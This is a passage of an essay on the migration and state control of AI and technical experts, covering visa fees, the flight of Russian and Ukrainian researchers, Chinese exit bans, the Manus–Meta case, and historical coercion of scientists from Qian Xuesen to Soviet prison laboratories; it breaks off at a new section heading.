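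Trump extended the proclamation imposing the $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year on September 18, even though the government could not collect the fee. *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that the extension credits the fee with a 92% fall in registrations by large IT outsourcing firms. That figure doesn't help much in judging the effect on AI talent, since these firms mostly supply programmers and support staff to other companies.

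A separate proposal could matter more for AI. In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition that counts toward the annual limit, including those for recent graduates of American universities, who are exempt under the proclamation. The fee would not apply to universities and other employers outside the limit, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103k fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026) notes. A start-up would therefore have to pay the fee to hire a new computer science PhD, but a university would not.

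A frontier lab could easily afford the proposed fee, since it may pay a senior researcher many times that amount every year. It can also use the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual limit. The fee would be harder on small AI companies and the junior researchers they hire. *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes a Wharton economist who expects the fee to push jobs overseas, as Glennon's results would predict.

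Other American rules affect people at an earlier stage. In May and June 2025 the United States stopped scheduling student visa interviews for about three weeks. In June it also barred most new students and workers from Iran, which had long sent many engineers to American graduate schools. The number of new foreign students at American universities fell by 17% that autumn, much less than in 2020, but reopening consulates will not reverse the fall if students expect to be refused or no longer want to come.

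### What other countries offer

Several governments have tried to attract researchers who cannot enter the United States or no longer want to live there. China introduced its K visa on October 1, 2025, for young foreigners with a degree in science or technology. Applicants need neither a job offer nor a Chinese sponsor. The United States offered similar terms to Soviet weapons scientists in 1992. But newcomers to China still have to find work, usually in a Chinese-speaking workplace, and China still has trouble recruiting foreign AI researchers.

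The European Union promised €500 million for 2025 to 2027 under the name Choose Europe for Science. Its main fellowships for researchers with a recent doctorate drew 17,058 applications in 2025, 65% more than the year before. These figures cover all subjects and applicants from everywhere, including Europe, so people leaving America may account for only a small part of the increase.

The University of Aix-Marseille in France offered places to researchers in the United States whose work was under threat there. It had 298 applications for about 20 places, and the first eight people arrived in June 2025. Britain set aside £54 million the same month to bring in 60 to 80 researchers. Schemes of this size could change a university department, but they would have little effect on the competition to build the most capable AI systems, because they pay for salaries and relocation but not for the enormous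 amounts of compute that frontier researchers also need.

Canada has drawn the fastest response. In July 2023 it offered work permits to 10,000 people who held American H-1B visas, and applications filled the quota within two days. Applicants did not need a job in Canada. An H-1B worker who is laid off usually has only 60 days to find another employer or leave the United States, so many applicants may have wanted the permit as insurance and never moved. In late 2025 the Canadian government announced up to C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad. Unlike the 2023 permits, this offer includes posts and research money.

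## Who leaves and who stays when war reaches a skilled workforce

Canada's 2023 permits went to people who already had jobs in the United States and could take their time moving. Skilled workers have had much less time in the wars since 2022. Software developers left Russia quickly and in large numbers, although very little of the fighting was there. Most Ukrainian scientists stayed in Ukraine despite constant attacks, and most foreign workers in the Gulf stayed through months of Iranian missile and drone attacks.

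### How many developers left Russia

*Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2022) tracked 15,543 very active developers using the locations they listed on GitHub, a website where developers share code. All of them had given a Russian location in February 2021, a year before the invasion of Ukraine. Wachs checked their profiles again in June and November 2022, and did the same for developers in Belarus, Ukraine and ten other countries in the region.

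| Location in February 2021 | New country by June 2022 | New country by November 2022 | No valid location by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7.4% | 11.1% | 13.2% |
| Belarus | 12.2% | 16.8% | 8.8% |
| Ukraine | 3.0% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Ten other countries | 2.3% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

Some of the Russians may have moved before the invasion, so the change between June and November 2022 is better evidence of the war's effect. In less than five months, the share listing a new country rose by 3.7 percentage points in Russia and by half a point in the ten comparison countries. President Putin ordered the "partial mobilisation" of 300,000 men during those months. The true share who left could be much higher than 11%, because some of the people who removed their location had probably left too. Others may have stayed but removed it because they no longer wanted foreign clients to see a Russian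 address.

Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, gave a similar figure in December 2022. He told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, or 10% of the IT workforce, had left that year and were still abroad (Interfax, *About 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022*, 2022). The Bell's *Russia’s IT exodus and the Kremlin’s futile efforts to reverse it* cites a source close to the ministry who put departures at 35,000 in the spring and 70,000 to 80,000 after the mobilisation order. An industry association had estimated that 50,000 to 70,000 left within about a month of the invasion, according to Fortune (2022). That estimate is higher than the source's spring figure, perhaps because it included people who soon went home. The association blamed sanctions, which had cut programmers off from technology they needed for their jobs.

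The developers who left had been more active than those who stayed, with a median of 204 code contributions in 2019 and 2020, compared with 171. They also had more collaborators in Russia, and 43% had worked on a project with someone abroad, compared with 24% of those who stayed. Similar ties had helped scholars get out of Nazi Germany. Part of these differences may come from the method, since active users are more likely to update their profiles and freelancers with foreign clients have a reason to say they live outside Russia.

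### Returns and new departures

In April 2024 the ministry announced that two thirds of the tech workers who had left in 2022 were back, according to The Moscow Times' *Two-Thirds of Tech Workers Who Fled Country Have Returned, Russia Says* (2024). The OutRush survey project found far fewer returns. Mironenko's *Are Russia’s war emigrants heading home?* reports that the survey covered 8,500 Russian emigrants in more than 100 countries, 43% of whom worked in tech, and that only 8% went back to Russia between the summers of 2023 and 2024.

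The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because OutRush's starts in 2023 and so leaves out the many people who fled in 2022 and went home within months. But the ministry had a reason to exaggerate. It seems to have issued its statement in response to press reports that more tech workers were seeking European residence permits.

A smaller wave of Russians began leaving in the summer of 2026, amid rumours of a second mobilisation, Ukrainian drone attacks, fuel shortages and new limits on internet access. Kovcheg, a group that helps emigrants, received nearly eight times as many enquiries in August as in May, according to ABC News' *Russians are still fleeing abroad, citing fears of a new mobilization* (2026), but there were no queues at the borders. People leaving now can follow a route that earlier emigrants worked out for themselves, as Meduza's *Russians are leaving again, amid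 repression, economic strain, Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026) points out.

### Draft deferments and cheap mortgages

Within days of the invasion, the Russian government began trying to keep its IT workers in the country. A decree of March 2022 let employees of accredited IT companies defer military service, which was then compulsory for men aged 18 to 27. Along with the draft age, the government raised the age limit for deferment to 30 from January 2024, according to Bashinform's *Russia has raised age limit for deferment from service for IT specialists* (2023). Applicants need a degree in an approved subject and an employment contract, and their employer must confirm their details, according to *The acceptance of applications for deferred service of IT specialists* (2024) from Tatarstan's digital development ministry. A man who leaves his job can therefore lose his deferment, so the policy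 ties him to his employer as well as to Russia.

In September 2022 the government also exempted IT workers from the mobilisation, along with staff in telecoms, media and banking, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Minister* (2022). Yet the larger wave of departures came that month. The exemptions did not cover every professional programmer, and the government could withdraw them by decree, just as it had granted them. The armed forces want technical staff too. In November 2026 recruiters were using a freelancing website to advertise IT jobs that were really military contracts, according to The Moscow Times' *Россиян начали заманивать на войну под предлогом работы IT-специалистами* (2026).

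The government also subsidised mortgages for IT workers, at first at an interest rate of 5%. More than 100,000 people have used the scheme, about as many as the ministry thought had left in 2022. The Moscow Times' *Айтишников оставят без льготной ипотеки из-за отсутствия денег в бюджете* (2026) reports that the scheme will cost 77.8 billion roubles this year and that officials may end it because the war has strained the budget. Nobody knows how many of the borrowers would otherwise have left. TASS's *Russia’s IT workers outflow wasn’t too high, didn’t seriously impact industry* (2022) reports that Shadayev himself mainly credited the supply of interesting work for keeping people.

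### Yandex and the academics

Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, employed many of the country's AI researchers. By November 2022 more than 10% of its 19,000 staff had left, according to another Fortune article (2022). Its chief executive, Elena Bunina, was on holiday in Cyprus when the war began and flew to Israel instead of going home. Several other senior managers moved to Israel, according to The Bell's *How the war divided Arkady Volozh and the Yandex management*.

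In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business. According to bne IntelliNews' *Yandex N.V. to reinvent itself after leaving Russia*, the parent kept about 1,300 employees and a data centre in Finland, and most of its research and development staff had left Russia after the invasion. The parent, now called Nebius, supplies computing power for AI. *Arkady Volozh's Second Act* (Benson, 2025) describes how Yandex's co-founder came to run it.

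Most of Yandex's 26,000 staff stayed with the Russian business, and the group abroad was only about 5% of the total. But its members had an employer and computers outside Russia, which most emigrants had to find for themselves. The Bloomberg columnist Lionel Laurent writes that the Kremlin apparently held back from nationalising Yandex because it feared losing more developers.

Academics left more slowly than programmers. *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers* (Lovakov, 2025) estimates from the addresses on published papers that Russia lost about 0.8% of its active researchers a year from 2022 to 2024. Computer science, physics and mathematics were among the worst-affected fields. Programmers could often keep a Russian salary while living in Armenia, and Shadayev said that 80% of the IT workers abroad still worked for Russian companies,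 but academics usually needed a new post. Mikhail Burtsev, an AI researcher who left in September 2022, got one of ten three-year positions at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, according to Bloomberg's *Ukraine War Brain Drain From Putin's Russia Is Far From Over*.

Other counts of departing academics vary widely. Profiles on ORCID, an international register of researchers, point to at least 2,500 departures from Russia in 2022 and 2023, according to The Moscow Times (2024). Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, counts more than 5,500 permanent departures in 2023 alone, but the data end that year, so they can't show whether people who first published from abroad in 2023 later returned. Ding also defines a departed scholar as someone who has listed only foreign institutions since 2014, which, taken literally, would exclude researchers who worked in Russia until 2022.

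### Ukrainian scientists

*War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) found that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers in 2022 than in 2021. The war had damaged 22 of the country's top 100 universities. The paper also found that among 535 of the most prolific scientists at those universities, 29 (5.4%) had since published with a foreign affiliation.

That is a rough measure of who had left. It misses people who had moved but not yet published, or who still listed only their Ukrainian address. It could also include people who never moved, since some foreign universities gave Ukrainians fellowships they could hold from home.

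Estimates of the share of Ukrainian researchers in general who moved abroad range from almost none to about a fifth. Only 0.2% of those on ORCID had recorded a move abroad by October 2022, but many people are slow to update their profiles. Ganguli and Waldinger also cite an education ministry estimate of 10% and a survey from early 2023 that found 18.9%. Surveys can overstate or understate the share, depending on who replies.

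According to a later official count reported in *Implications of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for the international mobility* (Hladchenko, 2026), 5,542 scholars, or 6.3%, had gone abroad, 4,887 had moved elsewhere in Ukraine, and 1,518 had joined the army. A separate tally found that the war had killed 146 scholars, some in missile attacks. *Ukrainian Wartime Astronomy and its Prospects* (2025), an article on the country's astronomers, gives a higher figure for those abroad, with up to 20% of researchers still there in 2025.

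Most of the scholars abroad seem to have kept their Ukrainian jobs. Hladchenko found only 782 who switched to a foreign affiliation in 2022 and 2023, up from 618 in the two years before, a small increase given the full-scale invasion. About 20% of those who left universities in 2022 and 2023 had written a paper in the world's top 10% by citations, compared with 10% of those who left in 2020 and 2021. Among those who left the National Academy of Sciences, the share fell slightly.

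Ukraine barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving on the first day of the invasion, which must have kept many scientists and developers there. But the ban cannot fully explain why people stayed, because women were free to go, and *The publication activity and migration trends of Ukrainian scientists* (2024) found that women in the social sciences and humanities did not leave en masse. Ganguli and Waldinger suggest that some scientists stayed because they felt attached to Ukraine or responsible for its science, and that even leading researchers need time to find a good post abroad.

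### The Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, and Iran responded by firing at the Gulf states as well. It launched nearly 3,000 drones and missiles at the United Arab Emirates, which shot down most of them. Six months later, the Gulf's foreign workers had largely stayed, according to *'No other option': Gulf expats hunker down between bouts of war* (2026), an AFP report in Gulf Times. Some had lost their jobs or taken pay cuts, but many came from countries where they would earn far less.

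By then the attacks had killed 41 people in the Gulf, where tens of millions live, so the risk to any one office worker was small. AFP's report also relies on interviews, and reporters in Dubai will mostly meet people who stayed.

Some Indian sailors, by contrast, pleaded for evacuation after attacks on ships in June, and others refused contracts in the region, according to Gaurav Kumar's opinion article *The Gulf Is Losing Its Workforce* (2026). About 20,000 seafarers were stranded in the Persian Gulf at the time. Ships were direct targets, and a sailor at home in India could avoid the danger by turning down the next voyage, while an accountant in Dubai would have had to give up a job, a home, and usually the right to live there.

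There is less evidence about AI specialists. Jassem (2026) reports in *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* that the Emirates ranked second in the world for net migration of AI talent. But that ranking came out only three months into the war and probably reflects mostly peacetime moves, so it cannot show whether AI specialists stayed after the attacks began.

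The damage to computing facilities is clearer. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in September, months after they were attacked. An engineer who depended on one of them could use the employer's computers elsewhere, if the employer had any, but could also have lost their main professional reason to be in the Gulf.

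### What separated leaving from staying

Physical danger is a poor predictor of who left. Ukraine was much more dangerous than Russia in 2022, but Russian developers were more than twice as likely as Ukrainian ones to list a new country.

Conscription had opposite effects in the two countries because Russia's border was open and Ukraine's was closed to most men. Roughly equal numbers of men and women left Russia's IT industry in the spring of 2022, but after the mobilisation order twice as many men as women left. Russia has since been uneven in its checks on men with draft papers. *Delivery of conscription summonses*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), describes airport officials stopping some of these men but letting others through because the officials could not see the summons.

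Military duty does not always drive people out, even when they are free to go. The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, estimated that about 8,300 tech workers, or 2.1% of the tech workforce, left Israel for a year or more between October 2023 and July 2024, while the army was calling up large numbers of reservists. Many Israelis believed in the war after the Hamas attack of October 7, while many of the Russians who left their country opposed Russia's war.

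The first Russians to leave mostly went where they did not need a visa, such as Armenia, Georgia, Turkey, Serbia and Kazakhstan. Wachs estimates that arrivals from Russia and Belarus nearly doubled the number of active GitHub developers in Georgia. For many, these countries were only a first stop. OutRush found that 58% of the emigrants who had settled in Georgia had since left, often for another foreign country, while only 1% of those in Western countries such as Germany and the Netherlands were thinking of leaving.

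Legal status also affected where scientists went. Israel gives people with a Jewish parent or grandparent a right to settle, and the number of Russian scientists moving there rose by 175% after the invasion, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024). The numbers moving to the United States, Britain and France fell by more than 20%. The American entry ban of 2025 has left Iranian engineers with fewer choices.

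Family could be a reason to stay, to leave or to choose a nearby country. Hladchenko cites research on Ukrainian scholars, often women with children, who chose Poland partly because they could keep in touch with relatives at home. During the attacks on Dubai, a Syrian woman there told AFP that her parents depended on the money she sent them every month. Going home would have taken her away from the attacks but left the family without her wages.

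She stayed because she had nowhere better to go. Wealthier Russians had more choice. The Bell reports that company owners were moving to Cyprus, the Emirates, the United States and the European Union, while most of their employees remained in visa-free countries. A leading AI researcher in Abu Dhabi would have even more choice, because labs in London and San Francisco would compete to hire them and help with the visa. AFP's report is therefore weak evidence that AI talent would stay in the Gulf through a longer war.

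## How states hold, draft or seize experts

Most foreign workers who stayed in the Gulf could have left if they were willing to quit their jobs. Governments often take that choice away from people whose knowledge they consider important to national security. At the mildest, they limit what foreign staff may learn or secretly offer experts money. More forcefully, they stop people at the border, conscript them or imprison them. Some governments have killed experts who worked for an enemy.

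### Limits on what staff may share

Under American export rules, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague counts as exporting it to that colleague's country, even if both are in an office in California. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The Commerce Department makes these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it determines the colleague's country by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The rules do not cover published research, or foreigners with a green card or refugee status. An employer bringing in an engineer on an H-1B or O-1 visa must state whether the job requires an export licence.

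The State Department has similar rules for military technology. J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work on an Air Force drone project. In 2008 a jury convicted him of illegally exporting military data, partly because the students had access to it, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

Deemed-export rules have had little effect on AI research, because most methods for training models are not on the control list. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule adding the weights of the most capable closed models to the list, but that May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Chinese citizens could usually still work at American frontier labs without a licence, if the labs were willing to hire them.

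In October 2022 the Commerce Department also began requiring US citizens and green card holders to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Within days Naura, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, told its American engineers to stop development work. The rule quickly deprived Chinese firms of expertise, but it could not make anyone come home, and people could escape it by changing nationality. AMEC, another Chinese equipment maker, listed its founder, Gerald Yin, as an American citizen in earlier annual reports and as a Chinese citizen in the one for 2024.

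### Secret recruitment and evacuation plans

The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands has never let it sell one to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with help from former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired. Recruiters offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. One veteran engineer received an identity card with a false name, then recognised former colleagues in the laboratory who were also using aliases.

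The prototype produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly twenty years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, so the recruits have probably saved China time. But they also had parts from older machines to study, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much of the progress was due to the recruits themselves.

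No law forced the engineers to go to China. The main legal obstacle was their duty of confidentiality to ASML, which is hard to enforce there. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment in California over stolen trade secrets, but the company that owed it went bankrupt and its founder continued to work in Beijing. Staff on China's chip project give up some freedom. According to Reuters, some slept at work during the week and had limited access to their phones.

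American officials have considered moving experts out of a rival's reach. In October 2022, Bloomberg reported that if China invaded Taiwan, the United States would consider evacuating the island's most skilled chip engineers in the worst case. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris had suggested something similar in the US Army War College's journal in 2021, as part of a plan to make Taiwan's chip plants useless to an invader.

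Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, told legislators that evacuating the engineers was unnecessary, because the plants could not run without foreign suppliers such as ASML. It would also be difficult. TSMC, the largest chipmaker, had more than 70,000 employees, most of them in Taiwan, and many would refuse to leave without their families. The US Army controlled the town and the roads when it moved 400 scientists out of Jena in 1945, but planes leaving Taiwan might have to take off under missile fire. The engineers would presumably have to volunteer, since American law does not let the US government order Taiwanese civilians to leave.

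### Exit bans and travel approval in China

China's border regulation, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on September 15, 2026. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other central departments can stop a citizen from leaving the country if the person has broken rules on export control or technology transfer in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no time limit on this ban, whereas people who endanger national security through crimes abroad face a ban of six months to three years after they return.

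The power has official limits. Song and Guan, two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, explain that there must be a violation, and that officials may not ban someone from leaving only because of their occupation or employer. The authorities must give written notice of the facts, the legal basis and how to appeal, unless this could affect national security or a criminal investigation. China's internet regulator has also said that the rules are not aimed at ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026).

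CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on trade controls, reads the regulation more broadly and thinks it allows bans wherever there is a risk to national security, even if nobody has broken a specific export rule. The wording supports Song and Guan, but the difference may matter little because the underlying law, in force since 2013, already lets central departments stop anyone who may endanger national security. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that such terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports.

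An engineer could break the technology rules without carrying anything across a border. Song and Guan warn companies that a conversation or remote access to a computer might count as a transfer, and advise particular care when a core team moves abroad or an employee joins a foreign competitor. A separate regulation on outbound investment, in force since July 2026, deals with companies that relocate. It bans transferring export-prohibited technology by "sending technical personnel across borders" or arranging training abroad, according to the Jerusalem Post.

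Leading AI staff in China also need permission to travel abroad, even if they have broken no rule. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval for such trips (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). According to Tom's Hardware, officials chose them for their importance to China's AI ambitions, not their rank, and some had previously only had to report their trips.

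Bloomberg also reported on September 28, 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that these controls now extend to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who need approval even for short trips. According to a summary of the report by the Taiwanese site Newtalk, this is not a complete travel ban, and it is unclear whether every restricted person's family is affected. Officials reportedly plan to add more people over time.

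The government has not published the rules behind these approvals. Order No. 841 can't be the whole legal basis, since Song and Guan find that it creates no general approval system. China has long required some officials, nuclear scientists and managers of state companies to get permission to travel, and it seems to have extended that practice to private firms. Requiring approval for families too makes researchers less likely to use an approved trip to escape, because a researcher whose children are in Beijing has a strong reason to return.

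### Manus and Meta

The clearest example of what exit control can achieve, the case of Manus, predates the regulation. Manus, a start-up with an AI agent for tasks such as market research, began in Beijing and moved its office to Singapore in July 2025. That December, Meta announced that it was buying the company for a reported $2 billion. Chinese officials objected that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, and they barred its two co-founders from leaving China, according to Fortune (2026).

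On April 27, 2026, China's planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw. Meta insisted that the deal was legal, and Manus's website already described the company as part of Meta (Chan, Leung and Chan, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). In August Manus announced that it would separate from Meta, which China Daily called a rare reversal of a major cross-border deal (*Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, 2026). Five days later the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the founders' travel ban once the sale was undone (cited in RTP, *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, 2026). By September the founders were running Manus independently again (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal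 collapses*, 2026).

China therefore managed to undo the sale of a company that had its headquarters and most of its staff in Singapore. The founders' travel ban gave China leverage, as did Meta's other interests in the country, where Meta earns billions of dollars from advertisers. Meta's engineers kept whatever knowledge they had gained from their Manus colleagues before the sale was reversed.

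Exit controls can also discourage people from moving to, or staying in, the country that imposes them. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told DW that restricting skilled workers would do more damage than restricting money (Prior, 2026, *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*). A Chinese researcher in California might hesitate to take a job in Beijing, or even to visit, and a student in China might leave before becoming important enough to need approval to go. The restrictions are too recent for good data on either effect. Returns from America were still increasing in the first eight months of 2026, though most of the well-known cases were in universities and many people had made their plans before May.

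### Qian Xuesen

The United States held the scientist Qian Xuesen for similar reasons. He came from China in 1935, studied rocketry at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 he went to Germany with an American technical mission and questioned Wernher von Braun. In June 1950 the army withdrew his security clearance because the FBI believed he had been a communist in the 1930s, which he denied. When he then decided to go back to China, customs officers seized his papers and immigration officers detained him for about two weeks.

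American officials then ordered him deported as an alleged former communist, but also stopped him from leaving. Wartime rules allowed the government to keep foreigners in the country if their departure would harm national security, and officials used these rules to confine him to Los Angeles County for almost five years. He could teach at Caltech but had no access to secret work.

In 1955 Qian got a letter to a family acquaintance in Beijing asking for help, and China raised his case in talks with the United States in Geneva. The Americans gave him permission to leave that August, just after China had released eleven captured American airmen. Whether the two releases were a deliberate exchange is disputed. He sailed in September and was soon leading China's new missile research institute.

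Holding Qian kept him from China for five years. By 1955 his knowledge of American missiles was out of date, but he was no less capable of training engineers or organising a programme. Dan Kimball, a senior navy official who had wanted to keep him, later called forcing him out "the stupidest thing this country ever did". American regulations still allow officials to stop a foreigner from leaving if the person seems likely to disclose defence information.

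### Drafting scientists

During the Second World War, the United States drafted young men under the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, and the Manhattan Project had trouble getting deferments for all the junior scientists and machinists it needed. In May 1943, the US Army formed the Special Engineer Detachment to assign drafted technical workers to the project. Russia instead tried to keep its programmers in 2022 by exempting them from service.

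By 1945 the unit had about 1,800 soldiers at Los Alamos and several thousand across the project. They built instruments, cast explosives and ran calculations for an army private's pay, while civilians working beside them earned several times as much. At first they had to attend inspections and early-morning exercise even after working late. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist in charge of the explosives work, complained that this was exhausting them, and a new commander relaxed the rules in 1944.

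Through the detachment, the project got workers it could hardly have hired otherwise. One of them, Val Fitch, worked on the timing equipment for the first atomic test and later won a Nobel Prize. But military discipline did not guarantee loyalty. Greenglass and Hall passed secrets to the Soviet Union while serving in the unit, as did George Koval, a Soviet-trained agent whom the army had drafted without knowing he was one.

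The United States could not draft AI researchers today without a new law, because the power to conscript anyone expired in 1973. It has a plan for conscripting health workers by profession, which Congress ordered in 1987. In 2003 the Selective Service System, the agency that would run a draft, proposed preparing to draft people with other scarce skills, such as computer specialists and linguists. The Pentagon did not adopt the proposal. In 2020 a national commission recommended a reserve that people with critical skills would join voluntarily.

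The president can use the Defense Production Act to make a company put government orders first, but that power excludes employment contracts. A frontier lab might have to accept a military contract, but its researchers could still resign. The army has so far recruited AI specialists by invitation. In June 2025 it made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil.

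### Soviet prison laboratories

Stalin's police imprisoned thousands of engineers, then realised they needed their skills. The police usually charged the engineers under Article 58 of the Russian criminal code, which covered sabotage and other "counter-revolutionary" crimes, and extracted confessions by beatings or threats. From about 1930 they put some of these prisoners to work in guarded design offices called sharashkas. The food was much better than in the labour camps, and prisoners who did well could hope for early release.

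The first well-known team of imprisoned designers, under Nikolai Polikarpov and Dmitri Grigorovich, produced the I-5 fighter in a few months in 1930. Andrei Tupolev, arrested in 1937, gave the police a list of specialists he needed, many of whom were already in camps. His team designed the Tu-2 bomber, and the authorities released him in 1941. Another group of prisoners, led by Vladimir Petlyakov, designed a high-altitude fighter that flew in December 1939. The authorities then ordered a dive bomber instead, and the group converted the fighter into one in about six weeks. The resulting Pe-2 became one of the most important Soviet aircraft of the war, with more than 11,000 built.

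Some of the work was highly original. While in a sharashka, Leon Theremin, the inventor of the electronic instrument named after him, designed a listening device that needed no battery or wires because a radio beam from outside the building powered it. In 1945, Soviet children gave the American ambassador a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States with the device inside. The carving hung in the official residence until the Americans found the device in 1952.

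The police had destroyed much of the talent they were trying to exploit. In January 1938 they shot Ivan Kleimenov and Georgy Langemak, two leaders of the institute where the rocket designer Sergei Korolev had worked. Korolev nearly died during months at a gold mine in Kolyma before they moved him to Tupolev's team in 1940.

### Attacks

In July 1962 Egypt tested rockets that German engineers had helped to build. Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, responded with an intimidation campaign. Heinz Krug, whose Munich company supplied the programme, disappeared that September. In November a letter bomb meant for the engineer Wolfgang Pilz badly injured his secretary, and another bomb killed five Egyptian workers at a rocket factory. A gunman shot at the guidance specialist Hans Kleinwächter in Germany and missed.

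The campaign had no legal basis in the countries where it took place. In March 1963 Swiss police arrested two agents who had threatened the daughter of another engineer, Paul Goercke. The scandal embarrassed Israel while it was seeking West German weapons, and the head of the Mossad resigned. West Germany later helped arrange jobs at home for engineers who would leave Egypt, and most of them had left by the mid-1960s. It is hard to separate the effect of the threats from that of the job offers. Egypt was also short of money and had never developed a working guidance system.

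Iran's nuclear scientists have faced a much longer campaign. Attackers killed four between 2010 and 2012, two with bombs attached to their cars, and in 2020 killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the head of Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Most analysts attribute the killings to Israel. In June 2025 Israel openly killed more scientists in air strikes. Its ambassador to France said 14 had died and predicted that their deaths would delay any bomb by years.

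The United States also tried to get Iranian experts to defect. Shahram Amiri disappeared on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009 and reappeared in America. He claimed the CIA had kidnapped him, while American officials described him as a paid informant. He went home in 2010, and Iran hanged him in 2016.

The early killings did not stop Iran from expanding uranium enrichment. It had fewer than 9,000 installed centrifuges at the start of 2010 and about 19,000 by late 2013. Centrifuge counts are a poor guide to progress on weapon design, which relies on far fewer people and happens in secret. The effect of the 2025 killings is also hard to measure, because Israel and the United States bombed the laboratories and enrichment plants at the same time. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, argued that the next generation of students could work from the surviving blueprints.

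Israel defends its strikes as self-defence. Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and the International Committee of the Red Cross does not generally count weapons research as direct participation. Some of the experts it consulted for its 2009 guidance thought there might be an exception for a civilian whose knowledge could decide a war, and gave the atomic scientists of the Second World War as an example. A government that believed AI could decide a war might make the same argument about AI researchers.

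### Can coerced people do creative research?

A state needs only border guards or a prison to keep an expert from a rival, and this can work even if the expert produces nothing. Several of the German specialists on Gorodomlya refused new tasks, but the Soviet Union still kept them from building missiles for the United States. Getting good work from experts is harder, because supervisors often cannot tell whether a researcher sitting at a desk is trying.

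The best evidence that coercion can produce creative work comes from the prison laboratories. The Pe-2 and Theremin's listening device were original designs, and their designers worked under men who could have sent them back to a camp. But they had advantages that many captives lack. Tupolev's and Petlyakov's groups included experienced colleagues and did the kind of work they had done when free. Their goal was clear because an aircraft's speed and range can be checked against targets. They could see that success led to release, and many wanted their country to be able to defend itself against Germany.

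The Germans deported in Operation Osoaviakhim were not offered freedom in return for success, and they worked less hard once they realized this. Comparing them with Soviet prisoners such as Tupolev suggests that prisoners work better when they believe success will free them. But a state that keeps this promise soon loses its best people, unless they have reason to keep working for it after their release, as Tupolev did.

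Fear may also damage the search for new ideas even when people are trying hard. Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso tested a mild version of this in a 2013 experiment in which participants managed a simulated lemonade stand. They could make small improvements to a familiar strategy or try a different one that might lose money at first. Those whose pay depended only on their later results explored more and were more likely to find the best strategy. The threat of being dismissed for poor early results made people explore less. The participants risked very little, so the experiment cannot show how a prisoner would behave. But a designer whose failed test might count as sabotage had a much stronger reason than they did to choose a safe design.

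The famous aircraft also make the sharashkas look more successful than they were, because failed projects attract less attention. Nobody appears to have compared the output of similar Soviet engineers in prison and at liberty. Tupolev was already the country's leading aircraft designer before his arrest, so the fact that he designed a good aircraft in prison, the Tu-2, is not evidence that prison helped him. Given the disruption and deaths, the Soviet Union would probably have had better aircraft sooner if it had not arrested its designers.

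Some AI work would be easy for a captor to check, such as getting an existing model to run on different chips or repeating a known training method. Choosing which new method to try is harder to check, since most experiments fail even when honest researchers run them. An unwilling researcher could recommend plausible experiments that they expect to fail, and another expert might need months and a lot of compute to show that they don't work.

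## What the receiving country gains and the losing country loses

Recruiting experts, or stopping them from leaving, is worth the effort for a government only if their presence makes a real difference to what the country can produce. The best evidence comes from the chemists who fled the Nazis and the mathematicians who left the former Soviet Union, because patents and journals record what other people in their fields did before and after they arrived. Bombing and laboratory fires provide a useful comparison because they destroyed buildings and equipment rather than removing people.

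### Émigré chemists and American patents

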